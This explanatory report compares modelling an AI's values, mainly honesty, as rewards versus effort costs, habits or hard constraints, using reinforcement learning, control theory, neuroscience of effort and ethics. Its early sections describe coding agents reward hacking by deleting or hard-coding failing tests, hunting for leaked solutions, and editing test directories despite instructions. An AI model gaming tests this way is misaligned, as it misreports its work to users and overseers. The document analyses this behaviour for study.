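# Modeling AI Values as Effort Costs Instead of Rewards

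## Rewards, costs and effort

Researchers who model decisions usually describe what an agent cares about as a reward that the agent tries to maximize. In such a model, an AI system that values honesty gets extra reward for an honest act, much as it gets reward for finishing a task. Another approach is to model honesty as a change in effort costs, so that lying takes the system more effort than it otherwise would, or telling the truth takes less, while the rewards stay the same. The two models often fit the same behavior, but their predictions can differ when conditions change, for instance when the system's computing budget runs low. It therefore matters which model better describes a given system, and which one its designers should aim for.

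### A coding agent and a failing test

A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until a task is done. Suppose a user gives it a program with a bug and a test that fails because of the bug. The agent can fix the bug, or it can leave the bug in place and stop the test from failing, for example by deleting the test or adding a line that returns the right answer for the exact input the test uses. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists both tricks among the known forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs a similar form, in which agents alter the testing software instead of fixing the program.

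The models that Gui observed typically began with an honest attempt and searched the project's history for a leaked solution once that attempt stalled. Effort alone may not explain the switch, because after a stall, honest work both takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. Separating these two changes requires a few definitions.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward by trial and error. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the agent tries to maximize its total. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates these terms with a bird that must choose between a field that had many worms yesterday and one it has not tried. For the coding agent, the actions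 are edits and commands, and the reward comes from passing tests.

A cost is anything subtracted in making a decision. Jensen's other illustration, a small grid with a cliff along one side, gives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −100 for walking off the cliff and −1 for every other step. The −1 is a cost of taking longer, written as a negative reward, so it matters very little whether a number is called a cost or a reward. Effort is narrower: it is the limited resource that an act uses up, such as mental control in a person, or computation and time in an AI. The effort cost is the amount subtracted for using that resource. The price of effort is how heavily a unit of effort weighs against a unit of reward, and it rises when resources are short. The stakes are the task reward that an agent gains by violating a value.

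In this report, a value is something an agent cares about, such as honesty. Reinforcement learning uses the word differently. Its value function gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from a situation if it follows a particular policy. In Jensen's grid, squares near the cliff score low under a random policy, even when they are close to the goal, because a random walker keeps falling off. The same squares score high under the best policy, but a high score doesn't mean that the agent cares about the square. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of AI research that infers people's values from their behavior. It argues that treating everything a person wants as one reward function conflates reward with value and flattens a hierarchy of values into a single scale.

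### Ways to hold a value

Suppose the coding agent earns ten points for a passing test and loses one point for every 10,000 tokens it uses. Tokens are the word-sized or smaller chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. An honest repair takes 40,000 tokens and a fake takes 10,000. The repair then nets six points and the fake nets nine, so an agent with no relevant values fakes the test. Honesty can enter this decision in several places.

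| How the agent holds honesty | Net points, repair | Net points, fake |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 | 9 |
| Reward term: five extra points for honest work | 11 | 9 |
| Surcharge: a fake takes 50,000 more tokens | 6 | 4 |
| Discount: a repair takes 35,000 fewer tokens | 9.5 | 9 |
| Hard constraint: the agent cannot fake | 6 | none |

A reward term is an amount added to what the agent maximizes when an act or outcome accords with the value. A surcharge is extra effort required for acts that violate the value. For example, training might leave an agent unable to make a dishonest edit without reasoning at length about whether it should. A discount lowers the effort of acts that accord with the value, as when an agent has practiced tracing bugs so often that the honest fix now takes less effort. No act can take less than zero effort, so in the example a discount can add at most four points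 to the repair.

The reward term and the surcharge both leave the repair two points ahead, so someone who saw only this choice could not tell which one the agent had.

If the bug is too hard for the agent, an honest attempt never passes the test. The stakes, which were zero when both routes passed, are then ten points. With the reward term, the honest attempt nets one point and the fake nets nine. With the surcharge, the honest attempt nets minus four and the fake nets four. The agent also fakes the test with the discount, as it does in every row of the table except the last.

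An added effort cost of 150,000 tokens would have stopped the agent from faking, but only until someone offered a larger reward. If the added cost grows without bound, no finite reward is enough, and the agent is in the same position as if faking were not an option. The cost has then become a hard constraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI failures, also treats costs as part of the comparison between choices and hard constraints as determining which policies are feasible.

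An instruction is not a hard constraint, however firmly it is worded. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent recalled an instruction to leave the tests alone and then created a new file in the project's test directory. Whether a new file breaks that rule is debatable, but the rule did not make the action impossible. Gui's setup did have hard constraints. The agents could read the project but not change it, and they could not access the network.

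### Default policies and KL divergence

A value can also be part of an agent's habits rather than a separate entry in its points or token counts. An agent's default policy is what it does when it spends no effort to do otherwise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, compare this policy to the path a rocket follows under gravity with its engines off, where any departure from the path burns fuel. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built a simulated agent from two neural networks, a simple one that learned habits and a more capable one that could override them. They trained the pair to earn reward while keeping the override close to the habit. When they removed the overriding network, the agent ignored its instructions and headed for the destination it had visited most often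 in training.

A coding agent's honesty could work in the same way. If the agent habitually traces bugs, it fixes the program by default, and it would have to work against its habits to fake a test.

Both of these models use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a policy departs from the default. For each option, the probability under the chosen policy is divided by the probability under the default, and the logarithm of that ratio is taken. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the chosen policy picks each option, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

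Suppose the coding agent repairs half the time and fakes half the time by default. Always repairing has a divergence from this default of 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, while repairing 73 percent of the time has a divergence of only 0.11. If a repair is worth one point more than a fake, and each unit of divergence subtracts one point, always repairing nets 0.31 points, the default nets 0.50, and the 73 percent policy nets 0.62, the best available. Piray and Daw illustrate their model with two options and an even default, and their optimum is also 0.73. An agent with this kind of effort cost therefore favors the better act without always choosing it, and chooses it more often as the reward grows or the effort cost falls.

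Compared with an even default, a lopsided one lowers the divergence of the option it favors and raises that of the other. If the agent repairs 99 times in 100 by default, always repairing has a divergence of 0.01 and always faking has one of 4.6. If the default gave faking zero probability, any policy that ever faked would have infinite divergence, which would restore the hard constraint.

### What an AI can run short of

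The most obvious measure of a language model's effort is computation, usually counted in tokens. Other measures are time, money and, for a robot, energy. Effort can also be measured as divergence from a reference model, which is the kind of default policy that matters most in training. Engineers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the model they started with.

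Anyone who claims that an AI's values work as effort costs has to specify the measure of effort, because these measures don't always rise and fall together. Running ten copies of an agent in parallel saves time but uses more tokens. A large model costs more money than a small one for the same number of tokens. The difference is sharpest for the fake test, which may take very few tokens but a lot of effort as measured by distance from what the reference model would normally write.

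*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives a worked example for personal assistants that run for weeks. The cost of running a task is the sum of the user's waiting time, the expense of checking the result, and the tokens used, priced by model size. The agent also chooses a hidden level of effort, whose cost rises with the square of that effort. In an experiment of 240 runs with two language models, motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, while a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is some reason to look for effort in the resources an agent uses rather than in how its prompt describes the task.

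Even the effort setting that many models offer is only a loose guide to how many tokens a model uses. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares the number of tokens reasoning models use on problems with the time people need to solve them. The match between the two was almost the same at low, medium and high settings. The paper interprets this as evidence that the setting caps effort without steering it. The statistical tests favored no difference between settings but, with only twelve combinations of model and task, did not establish it.

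*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) distinguishes the effort a person exerts from the effort a person feels. Felt effort can be strong enough that volunteers give up money, and some even choose physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions of a memory task. But someone absorbed in demanding work may barely notice the strain. Researchers still disagree about why effort feels costly. An effort cost in an AI requires only exerted effort. Tokens can be scarce, and an AI can count their use against an option, whether or not anything about the process is unpleasant. Su states that the framework does not assume agents have needs or feelings.

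### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between values as rewards and values as effort costs has no single founding text. Its parts come from several fields, mostly from work on other questions. Neuroscientists wanted to know why people avoid mental control and fall back on habit. Economists who study lying proposed a cost of lying to explain why some people turn down profitable lies. Much of the mathematics comes from control theory, which studies how to steer machines. Piray and Daw drew on it, and *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021) applies one of its standard methods, for steering a system at low cost, to human attention. The paper predicts that the cost of mental effort, like that of Su's hidden effort, is proportional to the square of the effort. The penalty for leaving a reference model comes from reinforcement learning.

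Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also rejects the view that motivation is reward maximization. Kiefer holds that living things maximize entropy, roughly the variety of states open to them, under constraints that play the role of reward, and that software agents lack real motivation. This view is related to the effort-cost view but does not specifically support it.

The closest thing to an explicit proposal of this idea is "Alignment as Cost", a chapter in *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026). Chai starts from the view in institutional economics that property rights make theft more costly than trade without making anyone less greedy, and applies it to an AI system of competing modules. When one module helps to fabricate an answer, the module that stores facts detects the mismatch and imposes a cost. Other modules add to that cost, and in later rounds fabrication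 becomes more costly than honest computation. This is a surcharge in the terms used above. Chai describes the architecture but reports no experiment showing that the costs would fall on the behavior they are meant to discourage.

Two details of Chai's account fit the coding agent badly. Chai holds that honesty usually takes little more computation than dishonesty, but fixing a hard bug takes much more than writing a one-line fake. Chai also lists the short-term performance that an honest system gives up as an ethical cost. That is a lost reward rather than effort, and counting it as a cost makes it hard to distinguish the cost model from the reward model.

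## When a cost and a reward come to the same thing, and when they do not

Modeling a value as a cost is equivalent to modeling it as a reward for some choices but not for others. An obvious objection is that the two models differ only in notation, because any cost is a negative reward. In Jensen's grid, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, and a designer could penalize tokens in the same way. An extra cost for lying would then be a penalty for lying, and "honesty as a cost" would be "honesty as a reward" with the sign changed. A little algebra shows which choices the objection is right about.

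### One choice at one price

The coding agent loses one point for every 10,000 tokens, and an honest repair takes 30,000 more tokens than a fake. Write λ (lambda) for the price of effort, in points per 10,000 tokens, and d for the stakes. Without any relevant value, the repair trails the fake by d + 3λ points. The agent might hold honesty as a reward term of v points for honest work, or as a surcharge of c units of 10,000 tokens on a fake. The repair's lead is then:

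- with the reward term, v − d − 3λ
- with the surcharge, λc − d − 3λ

The two formulas are equal whenever v = λc. In the earlier example, v was five points, c was five units and λ was one, so the two agents made the same choices whether or not an honest repair could pass the test. The stakes enter both formulas in the same way, so varying the size of the bribe would not show which agent was which. The objection therefore holds for this one choice at this one value of λ.

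If the token cost doubles to two points per 10,000 tokens and both routes still pass, the two methods lead to different choices. With the reward term, the repair nets seven points and the fake nets eight, so the agent fakes. With the surcharge, the repair nets two points and the fake loses two, so the agent repairs. A reward for honesty equivalent to the surcharge would now have to be ten points instead of five, because the surcharge is set in tokens and its value in points depends on the cost per token.

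Even at the original price, the agent with the reward term ends up with eleven points for a repair, while the agent with the surcharge ends up with six. This difference doesn't affect the choice between repairing and faking, but it could matter if the agent were free to turn the task down.

### A reward for honesty and a habit of honesty

When a value is part of the default policy, the agent incurs a cost for departing from its habits rather than for the act itself. Control theorists keep this cost separate from the rest of the objective. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014) add two costs at every step: one for how undesirable the current situation is, and one for how far the agent pushes the system away from what it would do by itself. One of their examples is a prosthetic device with a natural, low-energy way of moving.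 A user must spend energy to make it move differently. The user's wishes can change from moment to moment while the device's natural motion stays the same.

To compare the two ways of holding honesty, give two agents the same choice between an honest act and a dishonest one that earns d more points of task reward. One agent has an even default, so it has no habit either way, but it counts v extra points for acting honestly. The other agent counts no extra points but is usually honest by default. Each pays λ points per unit of divergence from its own default. In symbols, they maximize:

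- with the reward term, E[r + v] − λ·KL(π‖uniform)
- with the honest default, E[r] − λ·KL(π‖default)

Here r is the task reward, π (pi) is the agent's policy, and E is the average over what the agent does under π. We count v only when the act is honest.

The solution is simplest in log-odds. The log-odds of honesty are the natural logarithm of the probability of acting honestly divided by the probability of acting dishonestly. Log-odds of zero mean honesty half of the time, and log-odds of three mean honesty about 95 percent of the time. Suppose an agent shifts a little probability from the dishonest act to the honest one. Per unit of probability, it gains v and gives up d. Its divergence from the default also changes, at a rate equal to the log-odds of its policy minus the log-odds of its default. The agent does best at the point where v − d equals λ times that difference, which gives:

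log-odds of honesty = log-odds of the default + (v − d)/λ

An even default has log-odds of zero, so the agent with the reward term has log-odds of (v − d)/λ. If the honest default has log-odds of w, the agent with that default has log-odds of w − d/λ, because it has no reward term.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) gives the general form of this solution. The best policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(reward/λ). The same rule applies to sequences of decisions if each option's reward includes what the agent can expect to follow from it. If the default gives every option the same probability, the rule reduces to softmax, which Jensen lists as a common way to make a learning agent try options that don't currently look best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, covers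 this case as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

Now set both v and w to three:

| Price of effort (λ) | Stakes (d) | Honesty with the reward term | Honesty with the honest default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 1 | 4 | 27% | 27% |

When the effort cost λ is 1, the two agents behave identically, and raising the stakes d from one to four lowers their honesty by the same amount. They would match at any other stakes too, because d enters both formulas as −d/λ. When λ rises to 5, both agents stay closer to their defaults. The agent with the reward term has an even default, so its choices move toward 50–50, while the other agent's default is honest. When λ falls to 0.2, departing from a default carries little penalty. The agent with the honest default then departs from it for a single point of task reward, while the agent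 with the reward term can act on its preference for honesty almost every time.

A researcher could distinguish a reward term from an honest default by raising the stakes until the agent is honest half the time, its break-even point, and repeating this at different prices of effort. With the reward term, the agent breaks even when d equals v, which is three points at any price. With the honest default, it breaks even when d equals λw, which is 0.6 points at a price of 0.2, three points at a price of one and fifteen at a price of five. An agent with both would break even at v + λw, so its break-even points, plotted against the price of effort, would fall on a straight line that starts at v and has a slope of w. The test requires a way to change the price of effort without changing anything else about the choice, which may be difficult.

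Whether a cost and a reward come to the same thing also depends on what counts as an even default. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) describes several advantages of pulling an agent toward a uniform policy, such as better exploration, but notes that this choice is less obvious when there are many possible actions. Suppose the coding agent has one honest repair and nine ways to fake the test. A default that is uniform over these ten acts is honest only 10 percent of the time, with log-odds of −2.2. With a reward term of three, stakes of one and a price of one, the agent is then honest 45 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if the default were split evenly between honesty and faking. A modeler who treats all the fakes as one act will overestimate how well the reward term works, or will mistake the effect of having many ways to cheat for a dishonest habit.

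### Rewriting a habit as a reward

The original objection has a more sophisticated version. *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) shows that penalizing departures from any default gives the same result as using a uniform default and changing the rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.) Each act's new reward is its old reward plus the weight on effort times the logarithm of the act's default probability. That logarithm is never positive, so the added term is a penalty, and it is largest for the acts the agent is least likely to take by default.

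For the agent with the honest default, a penalty with a weight of one takes away 0.05 points for honesty and 3.05 for dishonesty. The difference is exactly the three points that the other agent's reward adds for honesty. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* subtracts the whole divergence from the reward, which makes the habit part of the reward and lets standard proofs about reward-maximizing agents apply.

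But the gap between the fines is λw, so it changes with the price of effort. The habit is equivalent to a reward term of fifteen points at a price of five, and 0.6 points at a price of 0.2. Conversely, a reward term of three points is equivalent to a default with log-odds of three at a price of one, 0.6 at a price of five, and fifteen at a price of 0.2. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to treat rewards as more basic than habits.

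The models differ in which number stays the same when conditions change. A model that treats the habit as a reward can match every choice the agent makes if it can use a new reward at each price. But it can't predict what the agent will do at an untried price unless the modeler already knows that the reward should grow in proportion to the price, which makes it equivalent to the habit model.

An effort cost cannot be rewritten as a reward when the default gives an act zero probability. The default is then a hard constraint, which no finite reward term can reproduce.

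### A discount is not a motive

A discount, which lowers the effort cost of acting on a value, differs from a reward term in another way. Suppose the coding agent can put any amount of effort e into checking its work before it reports that a bug is fixed. Each unit of effort brings a benefit of b points, and the effort cost is k·e²/2, which is quadratic as in Su's model of personal assistants. The agent maximizes b·e − k·e²/2. Extra effort adds b points of benefit and k·e points of cost per unit, so the agent stops where the two are equal, at e = b/k. With b = 4 and k = 2, it puts in two units.

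A reward term of four points per unit of checking raises the benefit from four to eight, and the agent puts in 8/2, or four units. Practice that halves k from two to one gives 4/1, also four units. An observer who saw only the extra checking couldn't tell whether the agent had come to care about it or had become better at it.

Suppose instead that nobody rewards checking, so b = 0. The agent with the reward term still puts in two units of checking, while the agent with the discount puts in none. If the benefit were eight points, the agent with the discount would put in eight units and the agent with the reward term six. A discount makes an act easier, which multiplies whatever motive the agent already has, but it doesn't add a motive of its own as a reward term does.

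To tell a discount from a reward term, a researcher has to vary the benefit, and removing it altogether is the clearest test. Changing the cost of effort, which was useful for detecting a habit, does not separate the two. Doubling that cost doubles k for both agents, and both cut their checking from four units to two.

An agent with a habit of honesty is still honest 95 percent of the time when nothing is at stake and honesty earns no reward, because dishonesty would take effort and gain nothing. The habit produces honest acts without any motive, while a discount produces them only where there is already a motive, and a surcharge discourages dishonest acts without favoring any particular alternative. So the claim that an AI's values work as effort costs is incomplete until it specifies which kind of cost.

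### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about duties and goals. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Many other moral theories include duties that forbid some acts even when their outcomes would be best, such as a duty to keep promises. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes how to turn such a theory into a consequentialist one by ranking outcomes according to whatever the theory treats as making acts right or wrong. A broken promise then makes an outcome worse, and the duty to keep promises becomes a goal. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory.

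The philosopher James Dreier had described the same strategy in 1993, including a version for absolute prohibitions. In a passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), Dreier gives a forbidden act a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. This is much like raising a surcharge until no reward can outweigh it.

Some of the apparent contrast between rewards and costs is really a contrast between caring about the state of the world and caring about one's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break his own promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. If broken promises are simply bad, Abe should break his, since one broken promise is better than two. Most people think he should not. Philosophers who want to express this judgment as a ranking of outcomes usually let the ranking differ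 from person to person, so that Abe's own promises count for more in his. A reward term for honesty can be read in the same two ways. An agent that gets more reward the fewer lies there are in the world would tell one lie to prevent two. An agent that gets reward only for the honesty of its present act would not, and neither would an agent with a large enough added cost on its own lies.

Dreier and Portmore disagree about what the rewriting achieves. Dreier holds that a theory of duties and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Portmore thinks they are different theories that explain differently why acts are right, and he finds the consequentialist one more attractive. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that these positions are incompatible, because a theory can't be more attractive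 than its rival if the two are the same theory.

Brown argues that some theories cannot be rewritten as consequentialist ones, because consequentialism, as Brown defines it, requires one ranking of outcomes that stays fixed from choice to choice. A theory might permit any act that produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as every alternative. If the available outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 120, this theory permits the acts that produce 100 and 120 and forbids the one that produces 80. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, it permits both 100 and 80. A fixed ranking would have to place 100 above 80 in the first choice and level with it in the second. One could let the value of an outcome depend on the alternatives, but Brown replies that there is then no longer a single thing called "the good" that everyone ought to maximize.

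The honest habit raises the same issue, but with the price of effort instead of the list of alternatives. No fixed reward term reproduces the habit, but one that varies with the price does. In the ethics debate, Dreier's equivalence requires two theories to agree about every possible case, so a match at a single price establishes little. Two agents that are both honest 88 percent of the time at a price of one, but differ by 34 percentage points at a price of five, fall far short of that standard.

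Other limits are disputed. Brown also holds that consequentialism can't represent moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Dreier responds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway, and Suikkanen (2020), in *Consequentializing moral dilemmas*, offers at least five ways to build consequentialist equivalents of them. *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* argues that the success of rewriting supports consequentialism, because consequentialists can account for duties and virtues, but theories of duty and virtue can't account for the importance of consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rewriting in the other direction, which undercuts this argument. For instance, a follower of Kant can say that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure, and so reproduce all the verdicts of a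 pleasure-maximizing theory.

Schroeder gives reasons to distinguish two theories even when they agree about every case. Happiness comes in degrees, and more of it in one place can make up for less in another. But a constraint such as "don't use people" divides acts into permitted and forbidden, with nothing in between. A single ranking can put every forbidden act below every permitted one, but this hides the category of acts that are wrong even though their results are better, which many philosophers care about. Secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes is an example.

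Schroeder also shows that a choice of notation can affect real decisions. Health economists often compare treatments by how many years of healthy life they save. The simplest calculation adds up the years and ignores who gets them. Economists know how to include fairness, and most people think it matters. But Christopher Murray, who set out how one widely used measure should work, proposed adjusting it only where there was a consensus on values, and he left fairness out because the evidence about people's views conflicted. Schroeder concludes that the version without fairness had an advantage because it was the starting point. Reward functions carry a similar risk. Once honesty is scored in points, it is natural to add them to the points for finishing the task, and it takes a special effort to ask whether the two should be exchangeable at all.

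### Virtues as ways of acting

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that neither Aristotle's virtue ethics nor Kant's ethics can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism. Hurley borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A virtuous customer performs the same kind of act, but only the virtuous customer pays for the right reasons, and Aristotle's ethics judges acts partly by the reasons behind them. A ranking of outcomes that ignores those reasons misses some of Aristotle's verdicts, but Hurley argues that including them just produces virtue ethics again, not a real form of consequentialism.

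The gangster example also illustrates a practical problem for anyone who evaluates AI systems. Two systems can behave identically in a test for different reasons, and the difference may become visible only when the incentives or effort costs change.

Several recent proposals would align AI to virtues, meaning settled ways of acting, instead of to goals. The essay *Aligning to Virtues* compares this option with three others. An AI with goals has an incentive to gain power to achieve them, which puts it in conflict with people who want other things. An AI with fixed rules is safer, but the rules will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. An obedient AI will help its users harm other people. Virtues such as integrity and kindness are more flexible than rules. An honest agent, for example, would avoid false statements and also try to make sure people understood it correctly.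 The essay argues that people also agree more about virtues than about goals. It concedes that virtues leave an AI more room for judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* suggests a structure for such virtues, summed up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly. The essay's main example is mathematics. Good mathematical work tends to lead to more good mathematics, and a mathematician pursues that future work by doing good work now. Seizing the world's computers might produce more theorems, but it isn't part of doing mathematics. The essay suggests that a practice like mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude such actions, though it treats the question as unsettled.

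Some proposals put virtues in the reward rather than in costs and habits. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, which also uses the formula "promote x x-ingly", defines a virtue as the sum of two capped rewards. One depends on how well the present act expresses the virtue. The other depends on how well the agent's future acts will express it, and has a smaller cap. Suppose the honesty of the present act is worth up to ten points, and all future honesty up to three. The agent would then give a slightly less candid answer now in exchange for much more honesty later, but it would never tell a lie that lost it eight points, no matter how much honesty the lie might bring about. The cap on the future reward prevents such a lie, and effort plays no part. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that anyone can rewrite any policy as a utility function, so the line it draws between virtues and ordinary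 goals is informal.

In the comments on *Aligning to Virtues*, a self-described committed consequentialist objects that caring about something just means caring about what happens to it. The commenter gives the example of an AI in charge of aviation safety. People want it to prevent crashes, so an honest, fair-minded system that gave little thought to consequences would be a poor choice. The commenter also argues that an AI committed to playing fair would tend to lose to a rival willing to do whatever it takes. Another commenter replies that a superintelligent system whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. The consequentialist calls this a caricature, which is fair, but so is the honest regulator who ignores consequences, because being virtuous doesn't rule out foresight.

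Another commenter argues that a training method reliable enough to instill exactly the intended virtues could probably instill concern for humanity directly, which seems to me a more serious problem for the proposal.

If so, virtues would be an unnecessary step. This objection assumes the two are about equally hard to instill, which nobody in the exchange shows.

*Aligning to Virtues* also claims that a consequentialist can talk itself into a white lie far more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty. The formula for log-odds suggests that this depends on whether the agent's commitment is only a habit or also a term in its reward. The price of effort is low for a system that reasons quickly and with little compute. At a price of 0.2, the agent that was honest only out of habit gave in 88 percent of the time when the stakes were one point. At the same stakes, an agent with both the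 habit and the reward term, each set to three, would be honest more than 99.9 percent of the time at that price and 97 percent of the time at a price of five.

Aristotle's account of virtue, as Hurley presents it, also has three parts: the virtuous person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging state. Choosing an act for its own sake is loosely comparable to a reward term, and a firm state to a default policy. But even an agent with both is honest only 12 percent of the time if the stakes rise to four points while effort costs stay low.

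## How the brain decides how much effort to spend

The comparison so far has taken effort costs as given. Researchers have measured them in people and tried to explain them. Each explanation implies a different way for a value to change these costs.

Most of this research concerns cognitive control, the ability to pursue a goal despite distractions or strong habits. A standard test is the Stroop task, in which a volunteer sees the name of one color printed in another, such as the word GREEN in red ink, and has to name the ink color. People find this harder than when the word and the ink match, but they have no such trouble reading the word aloud. People who get no instructions read the word by default, so naming the ink color requires cognitive control.

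### Choosing how hard to try

*The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) proposes that the brain decides how much control to use by weighing the likely payoff against the cost. In this theory, each control signal has an identity, which is the task it supports, and an intensity. The paper's model of the Stroop task is a small neural network in which strong connections link the printed word to speech and weaker ones link the ink color to speech. A signal for "name the color" boosts the weaker pathway, and a more intense signal makes the network name the ink color more often.

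To choose a signal, the brain starts with candidates that differ in identity, intensity or both. For each candidate, it estimates how probable each outcome would be and multiplies that probability by the outcome's worth. It adds up the results, subtracts the cost of the signal itself, which rises with intensity, and picks the signal with the highest total. In symbols, the expected value of control (EVC) is:

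EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Worth(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state includes both the situation and the person's own condition, such as how motivated they are. The value of an outcome is its immediate reward, which can be negative, plus the discounted value of the best EVC available afterward. So a student may have good reason to concentrate on a dull chapter that helps only on a later exam.

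Suppose that naming the ink correctly earns ten points and a mistake earns nothing. With invented numbers for accuracy and cost, the choice might look like this:

| Intensity of control | Chance of a correct answer | Expected payoff | Cost | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 70% | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 90% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 97% | 9.7 | 9 | 0.7 |

The best choice is an intensity of one, even though the person will then be wrong three times in ten. If a correct answer earned twenty points, the four options would net 6, 13, 14 and 10.4, and the person would choose an intensity of two. So someone who makes many mistakes may be able to do much better but have too little incentive to try harder.

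The best intensity of control depends on how much accuracy an extra unit would add, so a harder task doesn't always call for more control. If the ink were too faded to make out, concentrating wouldn't help, and the best intensity would be zero. Otto and colleagues review evidence that fits this. The heart and blood vessels show the most exertion when a task is hard but possible and success matters. Larger rewards also increase effort less when trying harder is unlikely to earn them.

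A value could enter the formula in several places. Imagine three people who care about careful work:

- The first counts ten extra points for a correct answer.
- The second finds control half as costly at every intensity.
- The third has practiced naming colors so much that they are right 90 percent of the time with no control at all, and 95 percent of the time at an intensity of one.

When a correct answer earns ten points, the first two people choose an intensity of two and the third chooses zero. All three are right 90 percent of the time. If correct answers stop earning points, the first person drops to an intensity of one and is right 70 percent of the time. The second stops trying and falls to 30 percent, because lower costs alone don't motivate effort. The third is still right 90 percent of the time.

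An experimenter might also identify the third person without stopping the pay, by measuring exertion. Common measures such as pupil size and heart rate would tend to show that the first two people were working and the third was not, but they could not distinguish the first two from each other.

### Where in the brain the choice might happen

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, chooses the control signal. In their account, the dACC monitors the task and the available rewards, estimates the EVC of each candidate signal, and passes the one with the highest EVC to the lateral prefrontal cortex, nearer the side of the head, which carries it out.

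Brain imaging gives this proposal some support. In one experiment, dACC activity rose with both the money on offer and the difficulty of the task. In others, it fell as people practiced, which makes sense if practiced tasks need less control.

The most direct evidence comes from patients awaiting surgery to remove part of the dACC. Surgeons recorded from single neurons there during a Stroop-like task and found that the neurons responded to conflict between possible answers. Before the operation, patients responded faster on a trial with conflict if the previous trial also had conflict, as though they had already increased their control. This adjustment disappeared after the operation.

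Single-neuron recordings and brain scans differ in one respect, though. In scans, dACC activity is higher when a conflicting trial follows an easy one, whereas the neurons fired more when it followed another conflicting trial. Shenhav and colleagues suggest that scans reflect the monitoring of conflict, while single-neuron recordings reflect the choice of a stronger signal. This is possible, but a theory that gives the dACC both jobs is compatible with either result, so neither tests it very well.

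Researchers still disagree about what the dACC does. One team found that models of learning explained the region's activity better than the team's own model of control. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* argues in response that the evidence for that particular model was already weak. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes the computations behind the region's roles in control and learning as still unclear. The EVC formula doesn't depend on the answer, because the brain could weigh payoffs against effort in another region or in several.

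### Putting a price on mental effort

Volunteers give up money to avoid a memory task called the N-back, in which they watch a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back, they only have to remember the previous letter, while in the 3-back they have to keep the last three in order and update them with each new letter. Otto and colleagues use this task to compare theories because several measures of effort give consistent results for it. People report more effort as N rises, and they usually pick the easier of two levels when given a choice.

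Researchers can measure these preferences in money. If a volunteer is equally happy to do the 3-back for $2.00 or the 1-back for $1.40, that person values avoiding the extra effort at 60 cents. Researchers have used a similar method to study the parts of a task, by asking what wages people would want for slightly different versions of the N-back. Ignoring distracting letters was one of the parts for which people wanted the most extra pay. Other experiments are based on research on animals looking for food. Volunteers can stay where they are or do demanding mental work to "travel" somewhere else, and their willingness to travel shows how strongly they want to avoid the work.

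People's ratings and choices depend on the context and the other options available, as well as on the task itself. Having an easy task is also different from having no task. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* points out that people find it unpleasant to do nothing and will work hard to escape boredom.

A price of 60 cents also combines everything that makes the 3-back less attractive than the 1-back. If people who cared about the purpose of the task accepted 20 cents instead, the lower price could mean that they had a lower effort cost or that they found the result more rewarding. We need a theory of where the effort cost comes from to distinguish these explanations.

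### Why a harder memory task costs more

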